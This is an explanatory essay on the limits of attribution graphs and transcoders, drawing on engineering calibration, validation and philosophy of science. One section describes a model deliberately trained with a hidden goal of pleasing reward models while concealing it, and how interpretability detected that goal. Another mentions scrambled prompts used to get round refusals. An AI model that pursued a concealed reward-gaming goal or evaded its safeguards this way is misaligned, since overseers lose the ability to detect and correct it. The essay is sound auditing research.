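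*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a control for the entire method. (The title refers to a dead salmon that seemed to show brain activity in a scanner when researchers skipped a statistical correction.) The researcher builds $B$ randomized networks that keep the original's architecture but destroy the mechanism in question, applies the same method to each, and scores the explanations it produces. If $T_{obs}$ is the score on the real network and $T_b$ the score on randomized network $b$, then

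$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{obs}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If none of 19 randomized networks matches the real network's score, $\hat{p}$ is 1/20, or 0.05. This test could also account for the researcher's freedom to choose the intervention's strength and layer, provided that the researcher repeats the search for the best choice on every randomized network, so that the search helps the real and randomized networks alike. Jacopin used this kind of control on two altered versions of Gemma, one with random weights and one with its trained weights shuffled. His intervention multiplied the starting probability by nearly ten million in the original model and by at most 99 in the altered versions.

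### What a passed test licenses

A researcher can conclude that a group of features influences the output on a given prompt, in the direction the graph shows, if three conditions hold. She chose the features, intervention strength, layer range and expected result beforehand; the result appears in the original model, beyond the direct effects that the setup guarantees; and matched random features don't produce it. If intervening on the intermediate group also has the expected effect, she has good evidence that the influence runs through that group.

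The addition experiments come close to this, although the strengths and layers weren't fixed in advance. They support the claim that on "calc: 36+59=", with attention patterns held fixed, Haiku uses features for the pair 6 and 9 to compute the last digit, largely separately from its estimate of the size of the sum. They don't confirm the weight of any single edge or the role of any one feature in a group, and they don't show how the features affect attention.

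## Claims that a mechanism is present and claims that it is absent

Attribution graphs are much better at supporting claims that a mechanism is present than claims that it is absent. An intervention that changes a model's answer is evidence that some mechanism was at work. But people who want to know whether a model is safe often need evidence of absence, for example that the model didn't act on a hidden goal, or that it has no hidden goal.

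Write $U(m,p)$ for the statement that mechanism $m$ contributes to the original model's output on prompt $p$. There are three claims to keep apart:

- The model used $m$ on this prompt: $U(m,p)$ is true.
- The model did not use $m$ on this prompt: $U(m,p)$ is false.
- The model does not have $m$: $U(m,p)$ is false for every prompt $p$.

A single prompt can show that a model has a mechanism but not that it lacks one. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies of Haiku "existence proofs" and say they can't guarantee that the same mechanisms operate in other contexts.

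Finding one mechanism doesn't exclude others. Haiku's graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas has a path through Texas features, and it also has direct positive edges from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. The claim that Haiku used an intermediate Texas step is well supported, but Haiku probably also took a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

### Why a presence claim can survive large errors

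Suppose the logit for "Austin" gets 3 from the Texas features and 7 from error nodes, so the graph explains less than a third of it. If a researcher suppresses the Texas features in the original model and the logit falls by about 3, those features contributed, whatever the error nodes contain. The unexplained 7 only limits how much of the answer she can credit to them. Without the intervention, her evidence would be weaker, because an error of −3 might be cancelling a contribution that the transcoder had overestimated.

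Lindsey and colleagues made a presence claim of this kind about a model with a hidden goal. Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others had trained the model to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's responses during training. Its training text included fictional documents about biases that reward models supposedly have. Further training rewarded the model for acting on some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to act more often on other biases from the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models.

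Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model and found a feature for the biases. In ordinary text, it was active almost only where the text discussed the fictional study or its biases. When they formatted 100 short questions and statements as a conversation between a human and an assistant, the feature was active on all 100. Without that format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem, and one of the biases concerns poems. The model had apparently linked these biases to its role as an assistant.

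They then suppressed this feature and several related ones. One bias was to add a verse about the poem itself, and suppression lowered the probability of such a verse from about 48% to about 12%. After a list of law schools, suppression reduced the share of samples in which the model recommended calling 911 from 42% to 6%, and the share in which it recommended voting from 56% to 0%.

When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". Its training had directly rewarded a bias toward chocolate. The graph has only a weak path from the bias features to this answer, and stronger paths from ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs. Training therefore seems to have taught the model to recommend chocolate directly. But suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". An analyst who looked only at the strongest paths would have called the answer a quirk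 about recipes and missed the goal.

### When the dictionary invents the mechanism

Claims that a mechanism is present can also be wrong. If a transcoder has memorised a passage, as with Olah's datapoint features, a graph may show the model recognising the passage as a whole even though the original network does not.

An invented feature can lead to both a false claim that one mechanism is present and a false claim that another is absent, because it may replace the real steps. In the Boolean network with the skipped step, the CLT's graph showed a false path from the inputs straight to the final answer and omitted the true path through the XOR results.

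Interventions in the original model can expose many invented mechanisms, but some are better tests than others. Removing a feature that was active on the prompt tests whether the model relied on that direction there. Adding a feature that was off tests only whether the model *can* respond to it, and many directions change a model's output if they are added strongly enough. The evidence for the hidden goal comes from suppressing active features, which caused a specific loss of the expected behaviour, so the mechanism is unlikely to be an invention. However, removing a feature may have little effect even when the model was using it, because a backup route can compensate.

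### What an argument for absence has to assume

When asked for the cosine of 23423, Haiku wrote that it was using a calculator, which it doesn't have, and gave an answer. Lindsey and colleagues saw no real calculation in the graph and think Haiku was guessing, but they "can't rule out" computations that the graph misses. For instance, Haiku might favour certain digits because the cosines of random numbers tend to lie near 1 or −1.

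To get from the graph to "Haiku did not calculate", an analyst needs four premises:

1. If Haiku had calculated, the dictionary would have contained features for the steps.
2. The analyst would have recognised those features from their labels.
3. No relevant part of the calculation ran through error nodes.
4. No relevant part ran through the choice of where to attend, or through features that stayed off.

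Somebody who is 90% sure of each premise should be only about 66% sure of all four, if they are independent.

Dictionaries have gaps, so the first premise often fails. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhyming words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or their CLT lacks features for some of the words, and the graphs don't show which. But a researcher can sometimes test the dictionary separately. Hanna and Ameisen found that the planning features in Qwen-3 models seem to represent the planned word in general, not only in planning contexts. So if a poem's graph has no "rabbit" feature, one can run a sentence about rabbits. If a rabbit feature is active there but not in the poem, that is much stronger evidence that the model didn't plan the word. This test is harder to apply to the cosine, because nobody knows what the intermediate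 steps would look like or which features to check for.

A dictionary can also contain the right feature under the wrong name, like the "_6 + _9" feature that looked like "sum ends in 5", or a feature that misses some of the cases it should cover. Ameisen and colleagues describe *feature absorption*, in which narrow features take over some of a broad feature's cases, leaving something like a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". An analyst who sees that this feature is off in a prompt about New York may wrongly conclude that the model didn't represent a U.S. city.

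In the hidden-goal model, five of the bias-related features had top examples that were hard to interpret, so a search through labels could easily have missed them. But one of the five was active on every conversation and on none of the control prompts, which suggests that comparing activations across prompts can find features even when their labels are bad. The analyst still has to choose the right comparison, which is easier for someone who already knows the goal.

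The third premise fails completely on a prompt that Ameisen and colleagues tried, which asks for an Office macro that finds and exfiltrates passwords, with the key words scrambled. The model refused. The graph has refusal-related features on the tokens just before the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the source of the refusal can't be traced.

Although the graph has no malware features, the model may still have unscrambled the words and understood the request. It may instead have refused because garbled text often signals an attempt to get round its rules. A graph full of error nodes is consistent with both explanations. It still supports the claim that refusal features were active before the reply, but not any claim about what the model didn't recognise in the scrambled words. Ameisen and colleagues aren't surprised by the errors, since the prompt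 is so unlike typical ones. Attackers are likely to choose unusual prompts, so graphs of other attacks may have the same problem.

An analyst can conclude more when the errors are small. Suppose the top answer leads the runner-up by 6, and the direct and indirect contributions of error nodes to that lead total at most 1 in absolute value. Then the errors didn't decide the answer in the local replacement model, though a mechanism hidden in them might have contributed a little. This doesn't support a claim that the model failed to detect something, since a model can detect something without its answer changing.

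A graph can have perfect coverage scores and still omit attention and suppressed features. An analyst can at best check for these directly, using QK attributions and contrasting prompts. The fourth premise is least plausible for tasks that consist mainly of finding something in the prompt and copying it, because attention does both.

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that the model didn't use the mechanism on this prompt. To conclude that the model doesn't have the mechanism, the analyst would also need a reason to think that at least one of the prompts she tried would have triggered it if the model had it.

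### Two routes to the same answer

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the connections in a circuit using terms from digital logic. Suppose two units feed a third. In an AND gate the third unit needs both, and in an ADDER gate the two contributions add up. In an OR gate either unit is enough, so each can act as a backup for the other.

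There are two standard ways to test $A_1$. *Noising* starts from a normal run and replaces $A_1$'s value with one from a corrupted prompt. *Denoising* starts from the corrupted run and restores $A_1$'s normal value. With 1 for a normal value and 0 for a corrupted one, the output changes like this:

| Gate | Noising $A_1$ | Denoising $A_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
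| ADDER | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Noising $A_1$ alone doesn't change the output of an OR gate, because $A_2$ is still active. A researcher who concludes from the unchanged output that the model didn't use $A_1$ has made a false absence claim, and she would make the same mistake about $A_2$ if she noised it alone.

Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising. Chen and colleagues work out that a greedy search, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that still matter at that point, recovers only part of an OR gate. It discards $A_1$ as useless, which makes $A_2$ essential. Methods that estimate every connection's effect from the same normal run find neither connection. Denoising recovers OR gates in full but misses parts of AND gates, so Chen and colleagues combine noising and denoising. Trying every combination of removals would also work in principle, but even testing all pairs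 among 200 features takes 19,900 experiments.

Attribution graphs have one advantage over circuits that consist mostly of a model's own components. A graph records what each active feature contributes without removing anything, so if a model has two routes to the same output, the graph shows both, provided the transcoder has captured them. A researcher can still miss a route when checking the graph by suppressing only one of them, or when one runs through error nodes.

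### A missing memory circuit in a 0.6B model

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied systems that let a language model store facts between conversations. In mem0, the system they mainly used, the model extracts facts from a conversation (Write), decides whether to add, update or delete stored memories (Manage), and later answers questions from them (Read). They made 200 graphs per operation for Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To test a circuit, they set its top ten features to zero and compared the change in the answer's probability with the change from zeroing ten random features in the same layers.

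For Manage, the circuit features mattered more than the random ones even in the 0.6B model, with a gap of 0.259. For Write and Read, they found no detectable gap below 4B. They infer that small models can decide what to do with memories before they have the mechanisms to extract and use the contents.

The transcoders for the different model sizes were not all of the same type, so poor transcoders might explain the missing circuits. Mao and colleagues checked how often each replacement model and its original ranked the same next token first. For the 0.6B model, the two agreed 98.7% of the time, equivalent to two misses in 150 prompts. Mao and colleagues describe this result as "ruling out decomposition quality as an explanation for the absence of extractive circuits".

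But the figure may be weak evidence about the transcoders. The definition doesn't specify whether the replacement model included the stored errors. If it did, near-perfect agreement was automatic. The tokens may also have been easy to predict, because the Write prompt supplies the output up to the word "User" and the test concerns the next token. In one of the paper's examples, "User is planning a trip to Hawaii", that token is "is", and "Hawaii" comes five words later.

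If the 0.6B replacement model does imitate the original this well, however, it must have some way of extracting facts, because the traced prompts were all ones that the original had handled correctly. High fidelity is therefore a reason to think that an extraction mechanism exists among the features and attention heads, and that the ten-feature test missed it.

In describing their method, Mao and colleagues write that a near-zero gap could reflect true absence, a computation distributed over many features, or the limits of the replacement model. The replacement model's fidelity bears only on the last. Distribution is a real possibility, since they use it to explain why the gaps shrink at 14B. The computation could also happen in attention, where their method could miss it because their transcoders cover only the MLPs and their tests hold attention patterns fixed. Extracting a fact from a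 conversation involves a good deal of copying, which attention heads do.

A further experiment shows how misleading a null result can be. The Write and Read features that carried 80% of the attribution were switched off while the whole memory system ran. The table gives the share of facts the system recalled.

| Model | Intact | Features switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.540 | 0.536 |
| 4B | 0.838 | 0.794 |
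| 8B | 0.900 | 0.240 |
| 14B | 0.922 | 0.968 |

The 0.6B model showed little effect, as one would expect if it had no circuit. But the 14B model showed no harm either, and it must have some means of extracting facts, since it recalls 92% of them. Even the 0.6B model recalled more than half.

The result also depends on the prompt format. In a second memory system, A-MEM, the Write step prompts for keywords and tags instead of sentences, and the 0.6B model did show a sizeable gap there. Mao and colleagues therefore restrict their conclusion about the order of development to mem0. Their evidence supports only the claim that no small group of MLP features dominates the first word of a mem0 extraction in the 0.6B model. Fidelity doesn't justify concluding from this that the model has no extraction circuit, and the recall figures are evidence against that conclusion.

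### Planning in smaller models

Hanna and Ameisen's claim about planning is better supported because it rests on the models' behaviour. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word and to prepare the text before it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" if it is going to say "accountant". Only the 14B model reliably wrote "an" where "an" was correct. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a".

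A model that always writes "a" can't be planning successfully on this task, and we can see that without a transcoder. Hanna and Ameisen also checked a competing explanation, that small models don't know the upcoming word. On the prompts about counting dogs, models below 14B could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Behaviour alone would have been misleading about the middle-sized models. The 4B and 8B models often failed to choose "an" correctly, but their graphs contained planning features. Multiplying these features by five greatly improved the models' choice of "an", while doing the same to random features didn't. So these models have a planning mechanism, but it is often too weak to determine their output.

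For the smallest models, the evidence is that planning features are seldom active. The claim that these models lack a planning mechanism depends on the dictionary, because a model whose planning features are missing from the dictionary would look the same as a model that doesn't plan. Multiplying the features' activations by five doesn't distinguish the two cases, since an inactive feature stays at zero. "Small models don't plan successfully on these tasks" is well supported, but "small models have no planning mechanism" is less well supported.

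In an experiment with rhyming couplets, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. In the larger models the second line often ended in the new rhyme, so the intervention was strong enough to have an effect. But the words leading up to the rhyme didn't make the new rhyme any easier to predict than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models mostly don't prepare the line for its ending. The automatic search for rhyme features missed a fair number of them, which could have weakened the effect. The 14B model also had occasional exceptions, such as a "say 'night'" feature that was active before it wrote "in the night".

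### Positive controls

A *positive control* is a case where researchers already know that the mechanism is present. If the method doesn't find it there, a null result elsewhere is only weak evidence that the mechanism is absent. The couplet experiment has a positive control for its steering, since the steering changed the rhyme.

Planting a mechanism is the most direct way to get a case where one is known to be present, as in the hidden-goal model. It shows that a graph can reveal a goal the model conceals. It is weaker evidence that graphs would reveal unknown goals, because Lindsey and colleagues knew what they were looking for and had trained the CLT on text that included the fictional documents about the biases. A dictionary trained on other text might have had no feature for those biases. A fairer control would give an analyst several models, some with planted goals and some without,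 and not tell her which were which.

Controls that use the model as it is take less work. For the scrambled malware request, one could make a graph of the same request in normal spelling. If malware features appeared, that would establish the first premise, that the dictionary contains them. It would not establish the other premises, because the errors on the scrambled words would remain.

Success on a few controls is weak evidence that a method rarely misses mechanisms. If a method found all ten planted mechanisms, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (at that rate, it would find all ten about 5% of the time). Planted mechanisms may also be easier to find than ones that develop in ordinary training.

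### Checking every feature

A more ambitious way to argue that a model is safe is to list all its features and check that none is dangerous. An Alignment Forum essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, traces this proposal to the paper *Toy Models of Superposition* and to Olah's later note *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), which describes long-term hopes for the field once researchers have dealt with superposition. With a complete list, researchers would not need to search for a prompt that activates a dangerous feature, because if no feature for deceiving users existed, no input could activate one.

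The essay argues that this strategy relies on a strong version of the idea that networks are made of features, and that this version is probably untrue even if weaker ones hold. Attribution graphs give some reasons for doubt. The largest CLT for Haiku leaves an average error of 21.7%, so its 30 million features are not a complete list. Larger dictionaries keep splitting features into narrower ones, so it isn't clear when a list would be complete. A list of features also doesn't show what they can do in combination. Features for reading files and for sending messages are each harmless on their own, but a program that steals passwords needs both.

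A person reading one feature a minute without stopping would need 57 years to read 30 million. Language models could do the reading, but their mistakes about labels would then carry over into the safety argument.

Lindsey and colleagues are optimistic about auditing models for concealed goals but warn against overstating how ready their method is. They discuss what it could add to a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They write that if the method found nothing wrong, this would probably justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, because there would be a significant chance that the method had missed the problem.

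The size of the update is easy to work out. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before looking, that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and $d$ the probability that the method finds it if it is there. Ignoring false alarms, the probability after finding nothing is

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}.$$

If the prior probability $\pi$ that a model has a hidden goal is 0.2, and the method would detect one with probability $d = 0.25$, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 0.16. If $d$ is 0.95, it falls to about 0.01. Nobody has measured $d$ for hidden goals in production models. The 0.25 is the share of prompts on which Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying, which is not a detection rate.

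Examining more prompts doesn't help if the dictionary has no feature for the mechanism, because every graph made with that dictionary will miss it. With a detection rate of 0.25 per prompt, ten prompts would all miss a mechanism only about 6% of the time if the misses were independent, but they aren't independent when they share this cause.

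## How science and engineering reason from substitute models

Engineers, statisticians and philosophers have long studied when a finding about a *surrogate model* (any simpler model studied in place of the system of interest) also holds for the system. An error node is one way to handle the difference between the model and the system, but other fields mostly use other methods because they need conclusions about conditions they haven't observed.

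### A discrepancy term instead of a stored error

Suppose engineers have a computer simulation of a physical system and some measurements of the real thing. The simulation has parameters $\theta$, such as a friction coefficient, that they can't measure directly, so they adjust them until the output fits the measurements. This is *calibration*. In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed treating the simulator as wrong even at its best-fitting parameters. A measurement $z_i$ taken at input $x_i$ then has three parts:

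$$z_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\eta$ is the simulator's output, $\delta$ is the *model discrepancy* and $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement noise. (The full version also multiplies the simulator's output by a constant.)

This resembles the equation for a transcoder, in which the original MLP's output is the prediction plus the reconstruction error. But an error node holds a value measured at one input, while $\delta$ is a function that statisticians estimate for every input, along with its uncertainty. They usually model it as a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs have similar discrepancies, so the estimate is more precise near the measurements than far from them.

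Researchers who study networks have an advantage over engineers because they can run the original on any prompt and measure the error there without noise. But they can't estimate the error on a prompt before running it. Engels and colleagues came closest, finding that a linear function of the model's activation can predict much of the size of an autoencoder's error and part of the error vector itself. Even that requires running the original far enough to get the activation.

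### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied what happens when an analyst leaves $\delta$ out. Their example is a machine that turns an amount of effort $x$ into an amount of work. The simulator is a straight line, $y = \beta x$, where $\beta$ is the machine's efficiency. Its true value is 0.65, but the real machine also loses work to friction, so it produces

$$\zeta(x) = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}.$$

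*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) fits the line to noisy measurements. With 11 measurements at inputs between 0.1 and 4, the estimated slope is 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 measurements, it is 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012. The true value is about three standard deviations from the first estimate and more than six from the second, so extra data makes the analyst more confident in a wrong value. The slope also depends on the range of inputs measured. With unlimited data, it is 0.565 for inputs between 0.1 and 4, 0.605 for inputs between 0.1 and 2, and 0.529 for inputs between 2 and 6.

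The table compares the real machine with the line of slope 0.565. The last column gives the discrepancy of a simulator that uses the true efficiency.

| Input $x$ | Real output | Fitted line | Real minus fitted | Real minus $0.65x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.39 | −0.39 | −0.90 |
| 20 | 6.50 | 11.30 | −4.80 | −6.50 |

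The fitted line has almost no error at $x = 3$, much like the clean graph in the absolute-value example. An analyst who stored that error and reused it at $x = 20$ would predict 11.3, but the machine produces 6.5. A simulator with the true efficiency as its slope and no discrepancy term extrapolates even worse.

Adding a Gaussian process for $\delta$ fixes part of the problem. Predictions at $x = 1.5$ become accurate and improve with more data. More data from the range up to 4 doesn't help at $x = 6$, and predictions get worse at larger inputs. The estimate of $\beta$ becomes much less certain but still misses 0.65. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), many in the field still consider Kennedy and O'Hagan's framework the gold standard for prediction within the range of the data, but not for learning parameters.

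O'Hagan traces the failure to the equation itself, because for any slope, some function $\delta$ makes the sum match reality exactly. At $x = 3$, a slope of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.25 gives 1.70, and so does a slope of 0.5 with a discrepancy of +0.20. With unlimited data, we could learn the machine's true curve over the measured range, but not how to divide it between simulator and discrepancy. Likewise, a transcoder with random weights matches the original network on the prompt for which the error was stored, because the error makes up any difference.

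Knowledge from outside the data does help. O'Hagan required the discrepancy to be zero and flat at $x = 0$ and falling at two larger inputs, because friction wastes no work when the machine is idle and wastes more as it works harder. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only with realistic assumptions of this kind.

Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, split the discrepancy into a part that remains at the true parameter value and a part that comes from using the wrong value. The parameter then has a unique solution if the analyst fixes the average of the first part over some range in advance, but the data can't show which average is right. For the simple machine between 0 and 4, that average is about −0.15. An analyst who supplied this number would recover an efficiency of 0.65, while one who used the default of zero would get about 0.57.

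In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (2026) present a Bayesian extension that adds a term for effects that a straight-line approximation misses. They report accurate predictions for mirrors used in chip manufacturing at temperatures far above those in the calibration data. Extrapolation can sometimes work, then, but it still depends on constraints that the analyst chooses.

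For a transcoder, the equivalent would be knowing what its errors are like, such as which kinds of computation it tends to miss. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, points out that model error often has structure, whereas measurement noise is usually assumed to be random. Researchers could learn to predict structured errors.

### Error bounds that don't need the right answer

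Engineers sometimes have to solve the same equations thousands of times with different settings, for example to find how heat spreads through a part made of different materials. With the *reduced basis method*, they solve the full problem for a few settings and approximate the solution at any other setting by combining those solutions. They can then guarantee a limit on how far this substitute is from the original solution without solving the full problem at the new setting.

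After discretisation, the full problem at setting $\mu$ is a system of linear equations, $A(\mu)\,u = f(\mu)$, which may have millions of unknowns. Let $\hat{u}$ be the cheap approximation. Putting it into the full equations shows by how much they fail to balance:

$$r = f - A\hat{u}.$$

The *residual* $f - A\hat{u}$ can be computed without knowing the true solution $u$. Since $f = Au$, it equals $A(u - \hat{u})$, or $A$ times the unknown error $e$.

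The other ingredient is a *stability constant* $\alpha > 0$ for which $v^T A v \ge \alpha \lVert v \rVert^2$ holds for every vector $v$. Applying this to the error gives

$$\alpha \lVert e \rVert^2 \le e^T A e = e^T r \le \lVert e \rVert\, \lVert r \rVert, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lVert e \rVert \le \frac{\lVert r \rVert}{\alpha}.$$

If the residual has size 0.02 and the stability constant is 0.1, the error is at most $0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2$, whatever the true solution is.

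The bound can be much larger than the error. Suppose there are two unknowns and $A$ multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 1. If the whole residual of 0.02 is in the first equation, the error is 0.2, which equals the bound. If it is all in the second, the error is 0.02 and the bound is ten times too large. *Goal-oriented error estimation for the reduced basis method* (2013) describes a related bound, for a single output computed from the solution, as very pessimistic. The exact stability constant also takes a lot of computation to find, so engineers use a lower estimate, which makes the bound larger but keeps it valid.

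This guarantee is possible because the equations are linear, so the residual determines the error. They are also *coercive*, meaning that a positive $\alpha$ exists, so a small residual can't come with an arbitrarily large error. *Accurate and efficient evaluation of the a posteriori error estimator* (2012) explains that the guarantee covers every setting in a stated set. Engineers also use the error bounds to build the substitute. *Basic Ideas and Tools for Projection-Based Model Reduction* (2019) describes a "greedy" algorithm that uses them to choose which full solutions to add.

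A transformer isn't linear, but one could attempt a similar argument layer by layer. Suppose no layer of the original multiplies the difference between two inputs by more than $K$. The gap between the original and the replacement model after a layer is then at most $K$ times the gap before it, plus the transcoder's error at that layer. If $K$ is 1.5 and the error is 0.02 at each of 18 layers, the bound is about 59, nearly 3,000 times the error at any one layer. The true gap would probably be far smaller, but the guarantee would be useless. Computing it would also require running the original MLPs on the replacement model's activations, whereas the reduced basis method is meant to check the error with little computation.

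Even a tight error bound would limit only the difference between the substitute's result and the original's. It would not show that the substitute had followed the same steps. The bound is also relative to the full equations, not the physical part, so it doesn't account for any physics the equations leave out.

### Where the tests were and where the model will be used

When engineers can't prove a bound on a model's error, they compare the model with experiments. In *Validation*, Roy and Oberkampf (2012) distinguish this from calibration, since a model adjusted to fit data still needs checking against new data. The *validation domain* is the set of conditions under which engineers have compared the model with experiments. The *application domain* is the set of conditions under which they want to use it, and it is often larger because experiments are expensive or impossible.

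Their example is a simulation of the thrust of a nozzle. In hypothetical tests at five pressures between 1 and 3 megapascals (MPa), the simulation and the experiments disagreed by 23.0, 25.0, 24.0, 26.2 and 28.8 newtons. The engineers want a prediction at 6 MPa. Instead of assuming that the disagreement stays the same, Roy and Oberkampf fit a line through it, which gives

$$\hat{d} = 20.28 + 2.56\, p,$$

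where $p$ is the pressure. At 6 MPa this is 35.6 newtons. They then add 9.7 newtons for the statistical uncertainty of the extrapolated line, for a total of 45.3. The allowance for model error at 6 MPa is therefore more than half as large again as the worst disagreement anyone measured.

The method assumes that the trend continues, and the simple machine shows that this is risky. With the true efficiency, its discrepancy is −0.07 at $x = 1.5$ and −0.25 at $x = 3$. A straight line through those points predicts about −0.63 at $x = 6$, but the true value is −0.90. *Predictions Outside the Validation Domain*, from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, warns that outside the tested region the main unknown quickly becomes whether the model's physical assumptions still hold.

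An average reconstruction error, such as the 11.5% for 18L's largest CLT, also describes only text like the text researchers measured it on. Applying it to the scrambled malware request is the mistake that Roy and Oberkampf's procedure guards against. Their procedure can't be copied directly because it needs a scale like pressure, and it isn't obvious how to measure the distance between an untried prompt and the tested ones.

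How much testing a model needs depends on what it is for. A National Academies chapter on validation and prediction ties the accuracy a prediction needs to the model's intended use. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' 2018 standard V&V 40 turned this idea into a procedure for computer models of medical devices. A company first states the question it wants to answer and the *context of use*, the exact role the model will play in answering it. It then rates the *model risk*, which combines how much the decision depends on the model with how serious a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence the company needs from software checks, comparisons with experiments, and arguments that those experiments are relevant to the intended use.

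A company might use a simulation of a heart stent to choose which size to put through a durability test, or use the same simulation in place of the test. The equations and the error are the same either way, but a mistake that would probably show up in the test could reach a patient if there is no test.

Attribution graphs have a similar range of uses. A researcher who uses a graph to choose the next intervention loses an afternoon of work if the graph is wrong. A company that used the same graph to justify releasing a model would need more evidence about the graph's errors, missing features and skipped steps than the researcher does.

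### Which relations carry over

Philosophers of science have asked more generally why reasoning about one thing can teach us about another. Chris Swoyer called this *surrogative reasoning* in *Structural Representation and Surrogative Reasoning* (1991), and argued that it works because the representation shares structure with its target. For example, we can add the numbers that represent the lengths of two rods to find their total length when laid end to end, because adding the numbers corresponds to joining the rods.

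A representation needn't share all of its target's structure. A typical underground railway map shows which stations are connected and in what order, but not how far apart they are, so a passenger can use it to plan a train journey but not to estimate how long it would take to walk between stations.

Swoyer also distinguishes two ways a mapping can carry over a relation. A mapping *preserves* a relation if the relation holds in the representation whenever it holds in the target. It *counter-preserves* a relation if the relation holds in the target whenever it holds in the representation. If the railway map preserves connections, it shows every real one, so a passenger who sees no line between two stations can conclude that no train runs between them. If it counter-preserves connections, every one it shows is real, so a passenger can rely on any line on the map.

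The same division applies to claims that a mechanism is present and claims that it is absent. A researcher who infers a mechanism in the original network from a path in an attribution graph assumes that the graph's paths are real. If she infers from a missing path that the mechanism is missing too, she assumes that the graph contains every real path. Interventions on a path test the first assumption but provide almost no evidence for the second. Both assumptions failed for the CLT of the Boolean network.

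In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), Wendy Parker argues that scientists should ask whether evidence confirms that a climate model is *adequate for a purpose*, such as projecting the rise in global temperature to within a given margin. She sees little sense in asking whether evidence confirms that the model is true, because scientists already know that climate models are false in many respects. In *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020), she adds that adequacy depends on who uses the model, how and in what circumstances, as well as on how the model relates to the system it represents.

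On this view, researchers can accept a graph with large errors if they only need to find one mechanism worth testing, but they need a faithful substitute to know which steps the original network took. If the graph's purpose changes after they test it, the old evidence may not support the new use.

### Local surrogates in machine learning

The closest relative of the local replacement model in machine learning is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). LIME explains one prediction of any model $f$ by fitting a simple model $g$ near the input $x$. For a text classifier, it deletes random words from the text many times, records the classifier's prediction for each altered version $z$, and looks for the $g$ that minimises

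$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for versions closer to the original text, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. The result is typically a short list of words, each with a positive or negative weight. In one example, a classifier that told Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy turned out to rely on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host".

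LIME's surrogate is fitted to the original model's behaviour in a neighbourhood of the input, and it may not match the original exactly at the input. The fit can be poor, but users can measure how poor. The local replacement model matches the original network exactly at the input, but nothing in its construction makes it match at nearby inputs.

LIME's explanation depends on the size of the neighbourhood. For the function $|x|$ at $x = 0.5$, a straight line fitted with equal weights to samples between 0.25 and 0.75 has a slope of 1 and fits perfectly. With samples between −1.5 and 2.5, the slope is about 0.37 and the line explains only about 40% of the variation. Each line correctly summarises its own neighbourhood, but neither describes the two neurons that compute the answer, because LIME uses only inputs and outputs.

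### Rudin's objection and the replies

Cynthia Rudin rejects this approach for high-stakes decisions, such as bail and medical treatment. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation built afterwards can't be completely faithful, because if it matched everything the original computes, nobody would need the original. If an explanation is wrong a tenth of the time and users don't know when, they can trust neither it nor the model it explains.

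Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a simpler model and criticised COMPAS because that model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin points out that COMPAS seems to use age in a nonlinear way that the simpler model didn't capture, so COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. The surrogate may therefore contain a mechanism that COMPAS lacks.

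One reply is that faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, say that perfect faithfulness may be unattainable, and suggest assessing how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. Will Fleisher, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), compares explanations of this kind to idealised scientific models, which can help people understand something because they leave out or distort parts of it. But an idealisation helps only when its users know roughly what it distorts, and in the COMPAS case they seem not to have known.

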